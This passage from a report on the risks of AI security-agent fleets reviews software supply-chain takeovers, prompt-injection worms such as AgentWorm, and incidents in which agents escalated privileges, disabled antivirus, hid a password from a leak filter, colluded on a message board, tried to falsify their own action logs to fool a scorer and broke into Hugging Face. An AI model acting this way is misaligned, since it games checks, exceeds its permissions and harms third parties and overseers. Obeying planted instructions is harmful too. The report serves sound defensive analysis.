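NotPetya, the destructive worm of June 2017, started from M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting and tax program. Customers' computers trusted its updates just as they would trust those of security software. Attackers broke into the maker's servers and, according to the security company ESET, hid a backdoor in at least three updates between April and June. Reuters reported that about a million computers in Ukraine had the program. On 27 June the attackers used the backdoor to release NotPetya, which spread through each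 victim's network using stolen passwords and leaked exploits. The chairman of the shipping company Maersk later said it had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The journalist Andy Greenberg, writing in *Wired*, traced that damage to a copy of M.E.Doc on one Maersk computer in Odesa.

SolarWinds' Orion, which companies use to monitor and manage their networks, is closer to a fleet of security agents. Hackers working for Russian intelligence got into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion and put a backdoor into updates released between March and June 2020. They added it before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the signatures were valid when customers' machines checked them. Signing commands, the main lesson from Hajime, does not help if the attacker can change the software before the owner signs it.

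About 33,000 customers used Orion, and SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 of them installed a corrupted version. It later estimated that the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. Several US government agencies were among the victims. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye traced an intrusion in its own network back to Orion. The hackers were spies and had a strong reason to use only a little of their access, because each extra victim would have increased their risk of discovery.

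In March 2026, attackers took over the security tool Trivy and used it to steal data. Trivy is an open-source program that looks for known flaws in software, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build a new version of a product. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, describes how the attackers took control. In late February they exploited a configuration mistake in the project's automated release system on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and obtained a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to corrupt two helper programs that run it inside customers' build systems.

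Many victims did not have to install anything new to be compromised. For one of the helpers, the attackers redirected 76 of its 77 version labels to malicious code, so a build system that requested a version it had used for years received the malicious code instead. That code stole passwords, keys and tokens, then ran the ordinary scan, so the customer saw the expected results.

Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, but according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), one of the helpers remained dangerous for about 12 hours. The attackers also got back in, and on 22 March they published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

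Estimates of the harm are rough. Phoenix Security's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) estimates that the attack reached 10,000 automated build pipelines. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 1,000 affected business environments and says the campaign spread to other software, including LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to connect to AI models. Aqua's paid product seems to have been unaffected. Aqua builds it on separate systems and adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review.

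### Captured consoles and credentials

Kaseya's VSA is a remote management program for managed service providers, the outside firms that run computers for smaller businesses. On 2 July 2021 a ransomware gang exploited a flaw in VSA servers that some of these providers ran themselves. The gang used the servers to send ransomware disguised as an update, and the agents on customers' machines installed it. Dutch volunteer researchers had reported the flaw to Kaseya in April, but the company had not finished fixing it.

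Kaseya estimated that 800 to 1,500 businesses were hit, out of the 800,000 to 1 million that its customers managed. That is less than 0.2%, but Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain, closed most of its roughly 800 shops because its tills stopped working. The share was small even though the gang, unlike the cautious SolarWinds spies, had reason to hit as many victims as possible. Fewer than 60 of Kaseya's direct customers lost control of their servers. Kaseya also shut down its own hosted service the same day and told its other customers to turn off their servers.

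The most recent large case involved one credential and no malware on customers' devices. ConnectWise, another supplier to managed service providers, sells a service that backs up data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software. Zorz (2026) explains in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* that each client's administrator gives the backup program broad permission to read and write the client's data without anyone signing in. ConnectWise held a credential that worked for every client that had granted this permission. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) adds that the credential was stored in ConnectWise's own Microsoft account, so clients could not have protected it.

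The security company Huntress found that the thief used the credential between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October 2026. The sign-ins moved from one client to the next every few seconds in a fixed order, apparently from a prepared list. Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants (each organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud). This count came from Huntress's own monitoring, so the total may be much higher.

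Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. Published totals for the number of tenants differ. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as writing that the group could "reach more than 2,250 tenants". The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) goes further and says the compromise "enabled access" to that many. Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gives a lower number in its title. Reaching 2,250 tenants during the 141-minute sweep would mean one every 3.8 seconds, which fits the pace Huntress observed.

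Microsoft pointed out that signing in does not prove theft, and it did not publish how many customers were compromised. It did find several tenants in which the intruders did more than sign in, for example by adding their own credentials so they could return. ConnectWise probably can't supply that number either. Its technology chief, David Raissipour, told Kovar (2026), in *ConnectWise CTO*, that the company could not see what happened inside clients' tenants, because someone posing as the backup program would connect directly to Microsoft.

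Defenders also had trouble telling the attack from normal management. Huntress saw other ConnectWise programs give themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 organisations. It thought this was probably ConnectWise's own automation, but in one other tenant a similar change was clearly hostile.

ConnectWise shut the service down on 17 October, two days after the sweep. *ConnectWise CTO On Cloud Backup Cyberattack* (Haranas, 2026) reports Raissipour's statement that the shutdown made the stolen credential useless and that later attempts to use it failed. The shutdown also left more than 2,300 of ConnectWise's partner firms without their backup service until 28 October. Even firms that had escaped the attack had to check. In *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026), one provider says it took several hours to establish that the attack had not affected its customers,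 longer than the whole sweep.

This was at least the third serious incident involving ConnectWise in under three years. In 2024 several groups attacked customers through ScreenConnect, its remote-control program. In 2025 the company disclosed a breach by a state-backed group that affected "a very small number" of ScreenConnect customers, according to The Record's *ConnectWise says nation-state attack targeted multiple ScreenConnect customers*. The Record also reports that attackers used a previously unknown flaw in N-central, a competing management tool from N-able. N-able said a "limited number" of customers were affected. Nobody has published a total for the N-central attack or the 2024 ScreenConnect attacks.

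### The CrowdStrike outage

A mistake by the security company CrowdStrike shows how far one bad update can spread when nobody is choosing targets. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside the operating system to watch for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a small file specifying what Falcon should look for. The file contained 21 fields of data where Falcon expected 20, so Falcon read past the end of its allotted memory and Windows crashed.

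CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows sensors were back online six days later.

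The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. The faulty file didn't delete or steal anything, so an attacker with the same access could have done much worse. This comparison may exaggerate the risk, because an attacker would first have had to get a malicious file through CrowdStrike's release system. But the file that crashed millions of machines had passed the company's automatic checks.

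### What rate these cases suggest

The incidents can be set side by side, although their units differ and several numbers are estimates by the companies involved:

| Incident | Within reach | Known harm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witty, 2004 | Exposed machines with vulnerable ISS software | More than 12,000 machines | Just over an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 1 million computers with M.E.Doc | 49,000 servers and PCs at Maersk alone | About ten weeks from the first backdoor to the attack |
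| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers broken into | About nine months before discovery |
| Kaseya, 2021 | 800,000 to 1 million businesses | 800 to 1,500 businesses | Less than a day |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (no attacker) | Windows machines that received the file | About 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes |
| Trivy, 2026 | About 10,000 pipelines | At least 1,000 business environments | 3 to 12 hours on the first day |
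| ConnectWise, 2026 | More than 2,250 tenants | 162 confirmed sign-ins | 2 hours 21 minutes |

The two ScreenConnect attacks and the one on N-central bring the total to seven takeovers from 2020 to 2026. This list is incomplete and omits, for example, the theft in late 2024 of a key that belonged to the remote-support company BeyondTrust and let Chinese hackers into the US Treasury.

Calculating a rate from this count requires knowing how many products could have been taken over, and no reliable number exists. As an illustration, suppose that 200 companies sell software with this much control over customers' systems, and that one of them has its software taken over each year. Each vendor would then have a 0.5% chance of this happening in a given year. A business that relied on five such vendors would have about a 2.5% chance each year that at least one vendor's software was taken over, and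 about a 22% chance over ten years.

The chance of being harmed would be much smaller, because the SolarWinds and Kaseya hijackers harmed less than 1% of the customers they could reach. At the SolarWinds share of about 0.6%, the same business would face a risk of roughly one in 6,700 a year. If the true number of takeovers were five times the known number, the risk would be about one in 1,300. Many businesses would reasonably accept either risk in return for software that stops more common attacks.

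However, the real risk could be considerably higher, because the count covers only attacks that reached customers through a vendor or its product. It leaves out intruders who break into a single company, steal an administrator's password and use the company's own management console against it. Such attacks rarely become public in any detail, but they are probably much more common than takeovers of vendors, because ransomware gangs often work this way.

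The other reason for caution is that the small share of victims is a poor guide to future attacks. After SolarWinds, the hackers had backdoors in far more networks than a team of people could easily have exploited by hand. AI agents could remove that limit. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that they can "attempt multiple breach paths simultaneously". A hijacker who wanted to cause damage rather than steal secrets would also have less reason to limit the attack to a few victims.

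The expected loss therefore depends mostly on rare cases in which someone uses all the access the software provides. A fleet of 10,000 machines with a one in 1,000 annual chance of total loss has the same expected loss as one that loses ten machines every year, but only the second is easy to survive. Past frequency is a poor guide to these extreme cases, because no publicly known hijacker of a major security vendor has yet tried to destroy every machine the vendor could reach.

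### Whether the ability to attack adds much

Supporters of agents that can break into systems argue that such agents would have little power beyond what management software already has. Most of these incidents support that argument. Kaseya's agents installed whatever the server sent, so the attackers who hijacked Kaseya's servers did not need agents that could break into anything. The SolarWinds and ConnectWise hijackers also relied on access that customers had granted to ordinary software.

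In a rough comparison, trusted access was far more useful to Storm-0940 than AI attack agents without it. The group used ARTEX, an open-source tool released in July 2026 in which AI agents carry out a penetration test with little human help. In the four days up to 14 October, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts and no successes, according to Kapko. The next day, the group used the ConnectWise credential from the same infrastructure and got into at least 162 tenants in less than two and a half hours.

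ARTEX still helped Storm-0940. Greig reports that most of Storm-0940's attempts on other organisations failed, but that it gained lasting, privileged access at many of them, in several cases within three hours of choosing the target. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes the evidence from the ConnectWise attack as consistent with a human operator steering scripted tools.

How much such a tool helps depends partly on who uses it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) describes state-backed groups using it to "accelerate their existing workflows", which implies that they could already do the work, only more slowly. The FBI warns that it also lets people with minimal technical skill run complex intrusions. A fleet of attacking agents would help both kinds of hijacker in the same way, and the agents would already be inside the network.

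NotPetya is the strongest evidence that the ability to attack other machines adds substantially to the damage a hijacked program can do. The poisoned M.E.Doc update alone would have given the attackers one Maersk computer, in Odesa. Because NotPetya could also break into neighbouring machines, it destroyed tens of thousands of computers, most of which had never run M.E.Doc. Witty could infect only machines with ISS software. If ISS's products had been attacking agents, someone who hijacked them could have used them against everything else on the same networks.

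Attacking agents might also get past defences that stop ordinary intruders. The FBI says ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and that in one set of intrusions, security software on the victims' machines blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network. If the owner had exempted a fleet's tests from such blocking, anyone who hijacked the fleet would get the exemption as well as the tools.

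The claim is therefore mostly right for an intruder who has captured the control channel and wants only the machines it manages. It is wrong for machines outside the fleet, and for an intruder who has captured just one agent and wants to reach another machine. The takeovers of the past two decades cannot show how often someone would hijack a single AI-driven agent, because almost all of them involved conventional programs, which are not vulnerable to prompt injection.

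## Whether AI agents can be turned, by an attacker or on their own

AI-driven agents are newer than the programs in those takeovers, and most of the evidence about them comes from laboratories. Researchers have hijacked agents using only text, and in some set-ups this worked most of the time. At least one real attack that began this way reached thousands of computers. Agents have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack, and in July 2026 hundreds of them did so together. Nobody knows how often either kind of failure happens in a working fleet of security agents.

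### Why security agents are exposed to hijack by text

Much of what a security agent reads comes from the people it is supposed to catch. A web server's log records whatever addresses visitors request, and a list of failed sign-ins contains whatever usernames strangers typed. An attacker may have written all of a suspicious file or email. Any of this can carry a prompt injection, an instruction that the agent may mistake for a legitimate one.

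The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) quotes researchers at Orca Security, who warn that intruders can plant instructions in "overlooked fields that are fetched by AI agents". An intruder could leave a line of text on one machine and wait for an agent that also has access to a second machine to read it, instead of breaking into the second machine directly.

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three conditions in which an agent can see private data, reads untrusted material and can send messages out. Anyone who can feed text to such an agent may be able to steal the data. A security agent nearly always meets the first two conditions. It meets the third if it sends its findings to an outside service or runs on a model in somebody else's data centre.

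### AgentWorm

Planted instructions can also spread by themselves. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on a person's own computer. An OpenClaw agent can run commands, edit files and talk to people and other agents on services such as Telegram and Discord. Every time it starts, it reads its standing instructions from ordinary text files, which it can also edit.

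The attacker in the experiment had no access to the victim's computer, but could post in a chat that the agent took part in, put up a web page, or publish an add-on in OpenClaw's public marketplace. The worm is text that an infected agent prompts another agent to copy into its standing instructions. The second agent then follows the text each time it starts and passes it on when it posts in a shared chat.

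Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the text stayed in the victim's file, a harmful command ran after a restart, and the victim passed the worm on during a later, routine conversation. The harmful commands collected information about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further orders from the attacker's website. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of five models, three routes and three commands, for a total of 2,250.

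| Model | Success at the first attempt | Success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% |

The overall success rate was 63%. Add-ons were the most effective route, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The researchers describe the add-ons as installed in advance, which may have made that route look easier than it would be in practice. Still, add-ons worked in more than half the trials on every model, including Kimi-K2.5. Conventional security tools have a similar weak point in their plug-ins and helper programs, as the Trivy attack showed.

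In a separate test of 90 infections, the text was still in the agent's file after five restarts in every case, and no agent noticed and removed it. The worm also travelled along chains of up to five agents. It spread more than four steps on average through web pages and add-ons, but only three through direct messages, because each agent reworded the text a little and the instructions grew vaguer.

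#### What stopped the worm

Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of defence on four of the models. The first was to add written warnings, copied from advice that OpenClaw users share, to the agents' standing instructions. General warnings to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. The most specific warning, which told agents never to change their own files because of a message, web page or add-on, reduced it to 37%. Once a file was infected, it contained both the warning and the worm's instructions, and the model often followed the worm's instructions because they were more concrete.

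Allowing only a few harmless commands stopped every harmful command from running, which reduced the success rate to zero as the researchers defined it. The worm still got into the agents' files in 75% of trials and spread onward in 70%, so an owner who looked only for damage would have missed it.

A sandbox, a sealed-off workspace that the system discards after each session, did stop the worm with every model, route and command. The agent could edit only a temporary copy of its files, so the worm was gone at the next start. This defense is convincing against a worm that has to save itself to spread, but less so against an instruction that does its harm within a single session.

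OpenClaw already included the sandbox, but hardly anyone seems to use it. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable configuration files on GitHub, and none turned it on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the owners of 29 of the 36 backup files had thought about security, since they required a password or similar check from anyone calling the agent. That check keeps out unauthorized callers but doesn't limit what the agent can do, as a sandbox would.

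Hermes Agent, a separately written program, scans add-ons before installing them and blocked the original harmful commands every time. After the researchers rewrote the commands, the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw with the same model. The scanner looked for suspicious commands and missed instructions in plain English.

Zhang and colleagues expect a slower spread outside the laboratory because real chats contain a lot of other traffic, people might notice an odd request, and some owners change the default settings. Their projection of a full epidemic also depends on an assumption about how many other agents each agent talks to, so it is less certain than the success rates for single infections, at least for these models.

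### Worms that cross between frameworks

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (May 2026) tried to produce worm text that would survive the kind of rewording that weakened AgentWorm's direct messages. They used one language model to write candidate texts, a second to summarise and paraphrase them as a working agent would, and a third to judge whether the result would still make an agent save it and pass it on.

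The researchers tested the worm on three open-source agent frameworks, the programs that connect a model to files, tools and chats. They withheld the names because the developers were still working on fixes. The worm spread through three steps across different frameworks without being adapted to each one, and nobody had to click on anything after the first text was planted. It also got agents with few permissions to hand work to agents with more. Each agent acted within its own permissions, so ordinary access controls had no violation to block.

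Zha and Wang's numbers are less detailed than AgentWorm's. Their analysis tool found 31 places in the three frameworks where text could be saved and later fed back to the model. In 26 of these, the framework presents the saved text to the model as part of a user's request, and in the other five as background configuration. Models followed the text more often when it looked like a request, but Zha and Wang describe the rates only as "high" and "lower". Their study is good evidence that such a worm can cross between products, though it gives little indication of how often it would.

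Their more general argument matters most for security agents. In ordinary computer security, letting a program read a file risks a leak, and letting it write to one risks damage. With a language model, reading can also lead to damage, because the text can change what the agent does next. A company can limit what most of its agents read, but a security agent has to read suspicious material to be much use.

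### Hijacks outside the laboratory

The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. On 28 January 2026 somebody filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package, and the agent did not treat the title as possibly hostile. According to Krebs on Security, which relies on an account by the security firm grith.ai, the attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update. Thousands of computers ended up running a copy of OpenClaw that had full system access and that their owners had not agreed to install.

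The attacker used text to hijack one agent at the vendor, rather than thousands of agents on customers' machines, and a trusted update then spread the attack. The attacker would have gained much less without the other weaknesses. Even an AI agent with a minor clerical job can become a way into a fleet's control channel if it works close enough to the release system.

In October 2026, Symantec found an agent built to carry out a complete attack without human help (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). It looks for AI models that their owners left open to the internet, takes them over, and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). People had already been doing something similar by hand. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught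 three operators using its decoy model servers to run hacking tools, two of which were autonomous penetration testers.

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, probably overstates the case in describing Symantec's agent as "recruiting other agents". Someone who sends requests to an unguarded model gets free computing power, but not control of the agents that normally use it. A company that runs its agents' models on its own servers still has good reason to restrict access to them, since an intruder could use an open model to drive the attack.

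Dave Gerry, head of the security company Bugcrowd, predicts that hijacked agents will become the most common way for attackers to get into companies. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* reports his prediction and adds that many of the recent cases involved agents that acted in unintended ways without being hijacked.

### Agents that broke in without orders

Irregular built a small network for a fictional company and gave AI agents three office jobs: looking things up in an internal wiki, saving files to a backup server, and drafting social media posts. The agents' written instructions did not mention hacking or security. In some runs of each job, agents broke through the company's defences.

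In the first case, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. The answer was only in a restricted document. One agent tried to open it, was denied access and reported that it had failed. The lead agent rejected this answer and demanded another attempt. The first agent then studied the wiki's software, found a flaw, gave itself administrator access and fetched the document.

In the second job, a user asked the backup agent to download a file that was in fact malware. After the antivirus program blocked it, the agent found an administrator's password on the server and used it to turn the antivirus program off. In the third, a user wanted a post that included a password. One agent objected, but another persuaded it, and together they hid the password in the post so that the company's leak filter missed it.

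Irregular describes the models only as standard public ones from leading AI companies. Its summary gives the frequency vaguely, as "a meaningful fraction of runs". Its full report adds that the backup agent was likely to refuse once the antivirus program had stepped in. The experiments show that the behaviour occurs, but they don't support an estimate of how often.

The prompts were also forceful. Irregular had told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and instructed it to have its assistants work creatively around any obstacle. In some runs, the lead agent then explicitly ordered its assistant to exploit weaknesses. The backup agent was instructed not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular defends such wording as common practice because it makes agents finish more of their work, but these examples are among the more forceful ones. The users in the second and third jobs were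 also acting maliciously, although they never asked the agents to defeat a defence.

The hacking was "unprompted" only in the sense that nobody told the agents to hack, though people did tell them to get past whatever was in their way. Irregular also cites a February 2026 case outside the laboratory, in which a coding agent hit a login barrier while trying to stop a web server. It found another way to gain full control of the machine and used it without asking.

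An attacking agent would be encouraged more strongly than any of these, because its owner wants it to treat "access denied" as a problem to solve. Whether getting in is a good result or a break-in depends only on whether the target is on the permitted list.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of misaligned agents began in a hacking test at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent one another. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

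The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret piece of text. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each supposedly cut off from the others. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages on a shared internal system.

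About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board. Within hours they worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without using the flaw. But the instructions said that only the intended method would count. From this and the research paper on the test, which they had read, the agents concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. They then spent days working together to fool this scorer, including by trying to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small, successful trials of such falsification in about 7% of the records.

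The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold information about the scorer. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online, and early on 11 July it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Other agents switched to the attack within hours, and about 700 took part, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board. By the next morning they had got into several private databases and code collections. Most had already stopped running when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, for reasons METR could not determine.

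In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some also wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and equipment to share. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, partly because they generally tended to help other agents.

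The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not included in its version of the test, so they could have received full marks by submitting the text they already had. Nothing in the findings suggests that they were hostile towards Hugging Face or planned to escape from OpenAI. This is only slightly reassuring, because the ordinary goal of passing a test was enough to lead hundreds of agents to break into another company.

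The agents' cooperation is the most worrying detail for anyone planning a fleet. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them began publishing keys for signing their messages, much as Hajime's author signed his commands. Once the members of such a group checked signatures, its owner would find it harder to break up the group by sending false orders.

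METR's account has limits. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, and could remove confidential details. METR reports that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, except where the text says so. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and they had to use AI to read most of the records, which were too long for three people.

More than one company has had this problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping from restricted environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has recorded dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Red Sky Alliance's *Four Disclosures, One Pattern* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that admitted in July and August 2026 that their models had reached other organisations' systems without consent. It notes that the cases differ in almost every detail, including who made the mistake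 and whether the model defeated a safeguard or found none.

### Shared failure

If all the agents in a fleet run the same model or software, they can share a tendency to fail in the same situations, even if they don't all fail at the same time. A failure in one agent is therefore a warning about the rest.

In AgentWorm's repeated attempts, success evidently depended a good deal on things that stayed the same from one attempt to the next, such as the route. The results for GLM-5 give a rough measure of this. The first attempt succeeded 48% of the time, so three independent attempts would have succeeded at least once about 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). The actual figure was 56%. The other four models also gained less from extra attempts than they would have if the attempts were independent. On GLM-5, the worm succeeded in 90% of trials with an add-on and 39% with a direct message.

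A text that works on one agent in a uniform fleet will therefore probably work on many others in a similar position. The attacker can rent or download the same model and test texts in private, rather than on the fleet itself, where failed attempts might set off an alarm. Some agents will resist by chance, but a text that works 40% of the time would turn about 4,000 of 10,000 agents that read it.

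Misalignment is correlated across agents for the same reason. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model. On 6 July, before the test began, OpenAI erased an earlier message board while repairing the system that held it. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had invented another. A few hours later, an agent that did not know about that one started the board that most agents later used. The agents probably kept arriving at the same idea because they were the same model facing the same obstacle.

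The correlation can extend to the agents that do the checking. METR analysed the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that it was lying. But if a company uses one model both to do the work and to review it, the reviewer may excuse what the worker did wrong.

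Running several models might reduce the problem, but some weaknesses affect many products at once. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports an attack that exploits language models' tendency to make things up and could be used to build a botnet. Researchers found nine of the most popular AI platforms vulnerable to it.

Uniformity also helps the owner, because a test on one copy reveals something about all of them and a single update can correct a fault everywhere. Whether this benefit outweighs the danger depends on whether the owner finds the fault before an attacker does.

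### How a production fleet would differ

A company's security agents would be harder to reach than the OpenClaw agents in Zhang and colleagues' trials, because they do not need to join public chats, accept advice from strangers' agents or install add-ons from an open marketplace. None of the five models in those trials came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and all are now several months old. Newer models may resist attacks better, but the trials did not test this.

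Other differences make a security fleet more vulnerable. The sandbox worked because nothing the agent wrote reached the real computer, but an agent that repairs computers has to make lasting changes to them. Keeping the agent's own orders in a file it cannot edit would block AgentWorm's method of survival, but it would not stop an instruction that the agent obeys at once. Agents in a system such as Microsoft's Perception also read from one shared picture of the network, so hostile text in that picture could reach many of them without spreading from agent to agent.

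OpenAI's test was unusual. The main model was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, the filters that normally block hacking requests were off, and some agents had large enough budgets to run for days. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public sale, and an owner of attacking agents would probably have to relax the same filters for the agents to do their work. Microsoft's penetration tester, which sometimes failed its boundary tests, also ran on a publicly available model.

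Impossible tasks may not be unusual for internal security agents. An agent ordered to find a way into a well-secured server has been given one, and this will happen more often as the company's defences improve. If the owner judges agents by how many break-ins they achieve, agents on the most secure networks will be under the most pressure to go beyond their permitted targets. The owner can reduce that pressure by accepting "no way in found" as a successful result, but would then need another way to tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

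## How fast compromise would spread through a fleet

An intruder who captured a fleet's central server could compromise every device within minutes. Spreading from device to device would probably take hours or days. Equations from epidemiology describe this slower spread, and researchers have checked them against real worms. They are a reasonable starting point for a fleet of security agents, although several of their assumptions would not hold there.

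### The growth of a scanning worm

A scanning worm tries internet addresses at random until it finds a machine with the flaw it exploits. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread using these quantities:

- N is the number of vulnerable machines.
- a is the share of them that have the worm at time t.
- K is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when nearly all the others are still clean.

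If each infected machine tries s random addresses a second out of A possible ones, each address belongs to one of the N vulnerable machines with probability N/A. Each infected machine therefore reaches K = sN/A vulnerable machines a second on average.

At time t there are Na infected machines. During a short interval dt, each finds K dt vulnerable machines, but a share a of those already have the worm, so only K(1 − a) dt are new. The number of new infections is therefore

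N da = Na × K(1 − a) dt

and dividing both sides by N and dt gives

da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

The solution is the logistic curve,

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T))),

where e is about 2.718 and T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm. If the worm starts on one machine at time zero, T = ln(N − 1)/K, where ln is the natural logarithm. At first, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.693/K. Growth slows later because more of the worm's attempts reach machines it already has.

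The race that Weaver and Ellis simulated had 300,000 vulnerable machines, 200 scans a second and 2^32 addresses, so K = 200 × 300,000 / 2^32, or about 0.014 per second. The worm doubles every 50 seconds and reaches half the machines in about 15 minutes. It takes nearly ten minutes to infect the first 1% and only eleven more to get from 1% to 99%, so anyone watching would see very little for almost half of its run.

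Population size has only a small effect on how quickly compromise spreads. If K stayed the same, a population ten times larger would delay the halfway point by less than three minutes.

### Code Red and Slammer

The first version of Code Red, in July 2001, barely spread because every copy tried the same sequence of addresses. Somebody corrected the mistake, and the new version began spreading rapidly on 19 July. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to one site's record of the worm's probes and got a growth rate of K = 1.8 an hour, or a doubling every 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 37 minutes.

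Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected machines in about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. A logistic curve with growth rate K and a population of N machines is steepest when half the machines are infected, where it adds KN/4 machines per unit of time. With N set to 359,104, Staniford and colleagues' K would give a peak of about 2,700 a minute and a doubling time of 37 minutes would give about 1,700, so the measured peak falls between the two.

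Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues measured K at only 0.7 an hour in this second outbreak. Because K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, they inferred that this number had fallen to a little under 40% of its earlier level. Patching some machines had also slowed the worm's spread among the unpatched ones.

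In January 2003, Slammer spread far faster than Code Red. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second in the early phase. With the roughly 75,000 machines that Moore and colleagues counted, the formula for K predicts that infections would double every ten seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

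Network administrators responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise. This relieved congested networks, but the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before the blocking began.

### Hit lists

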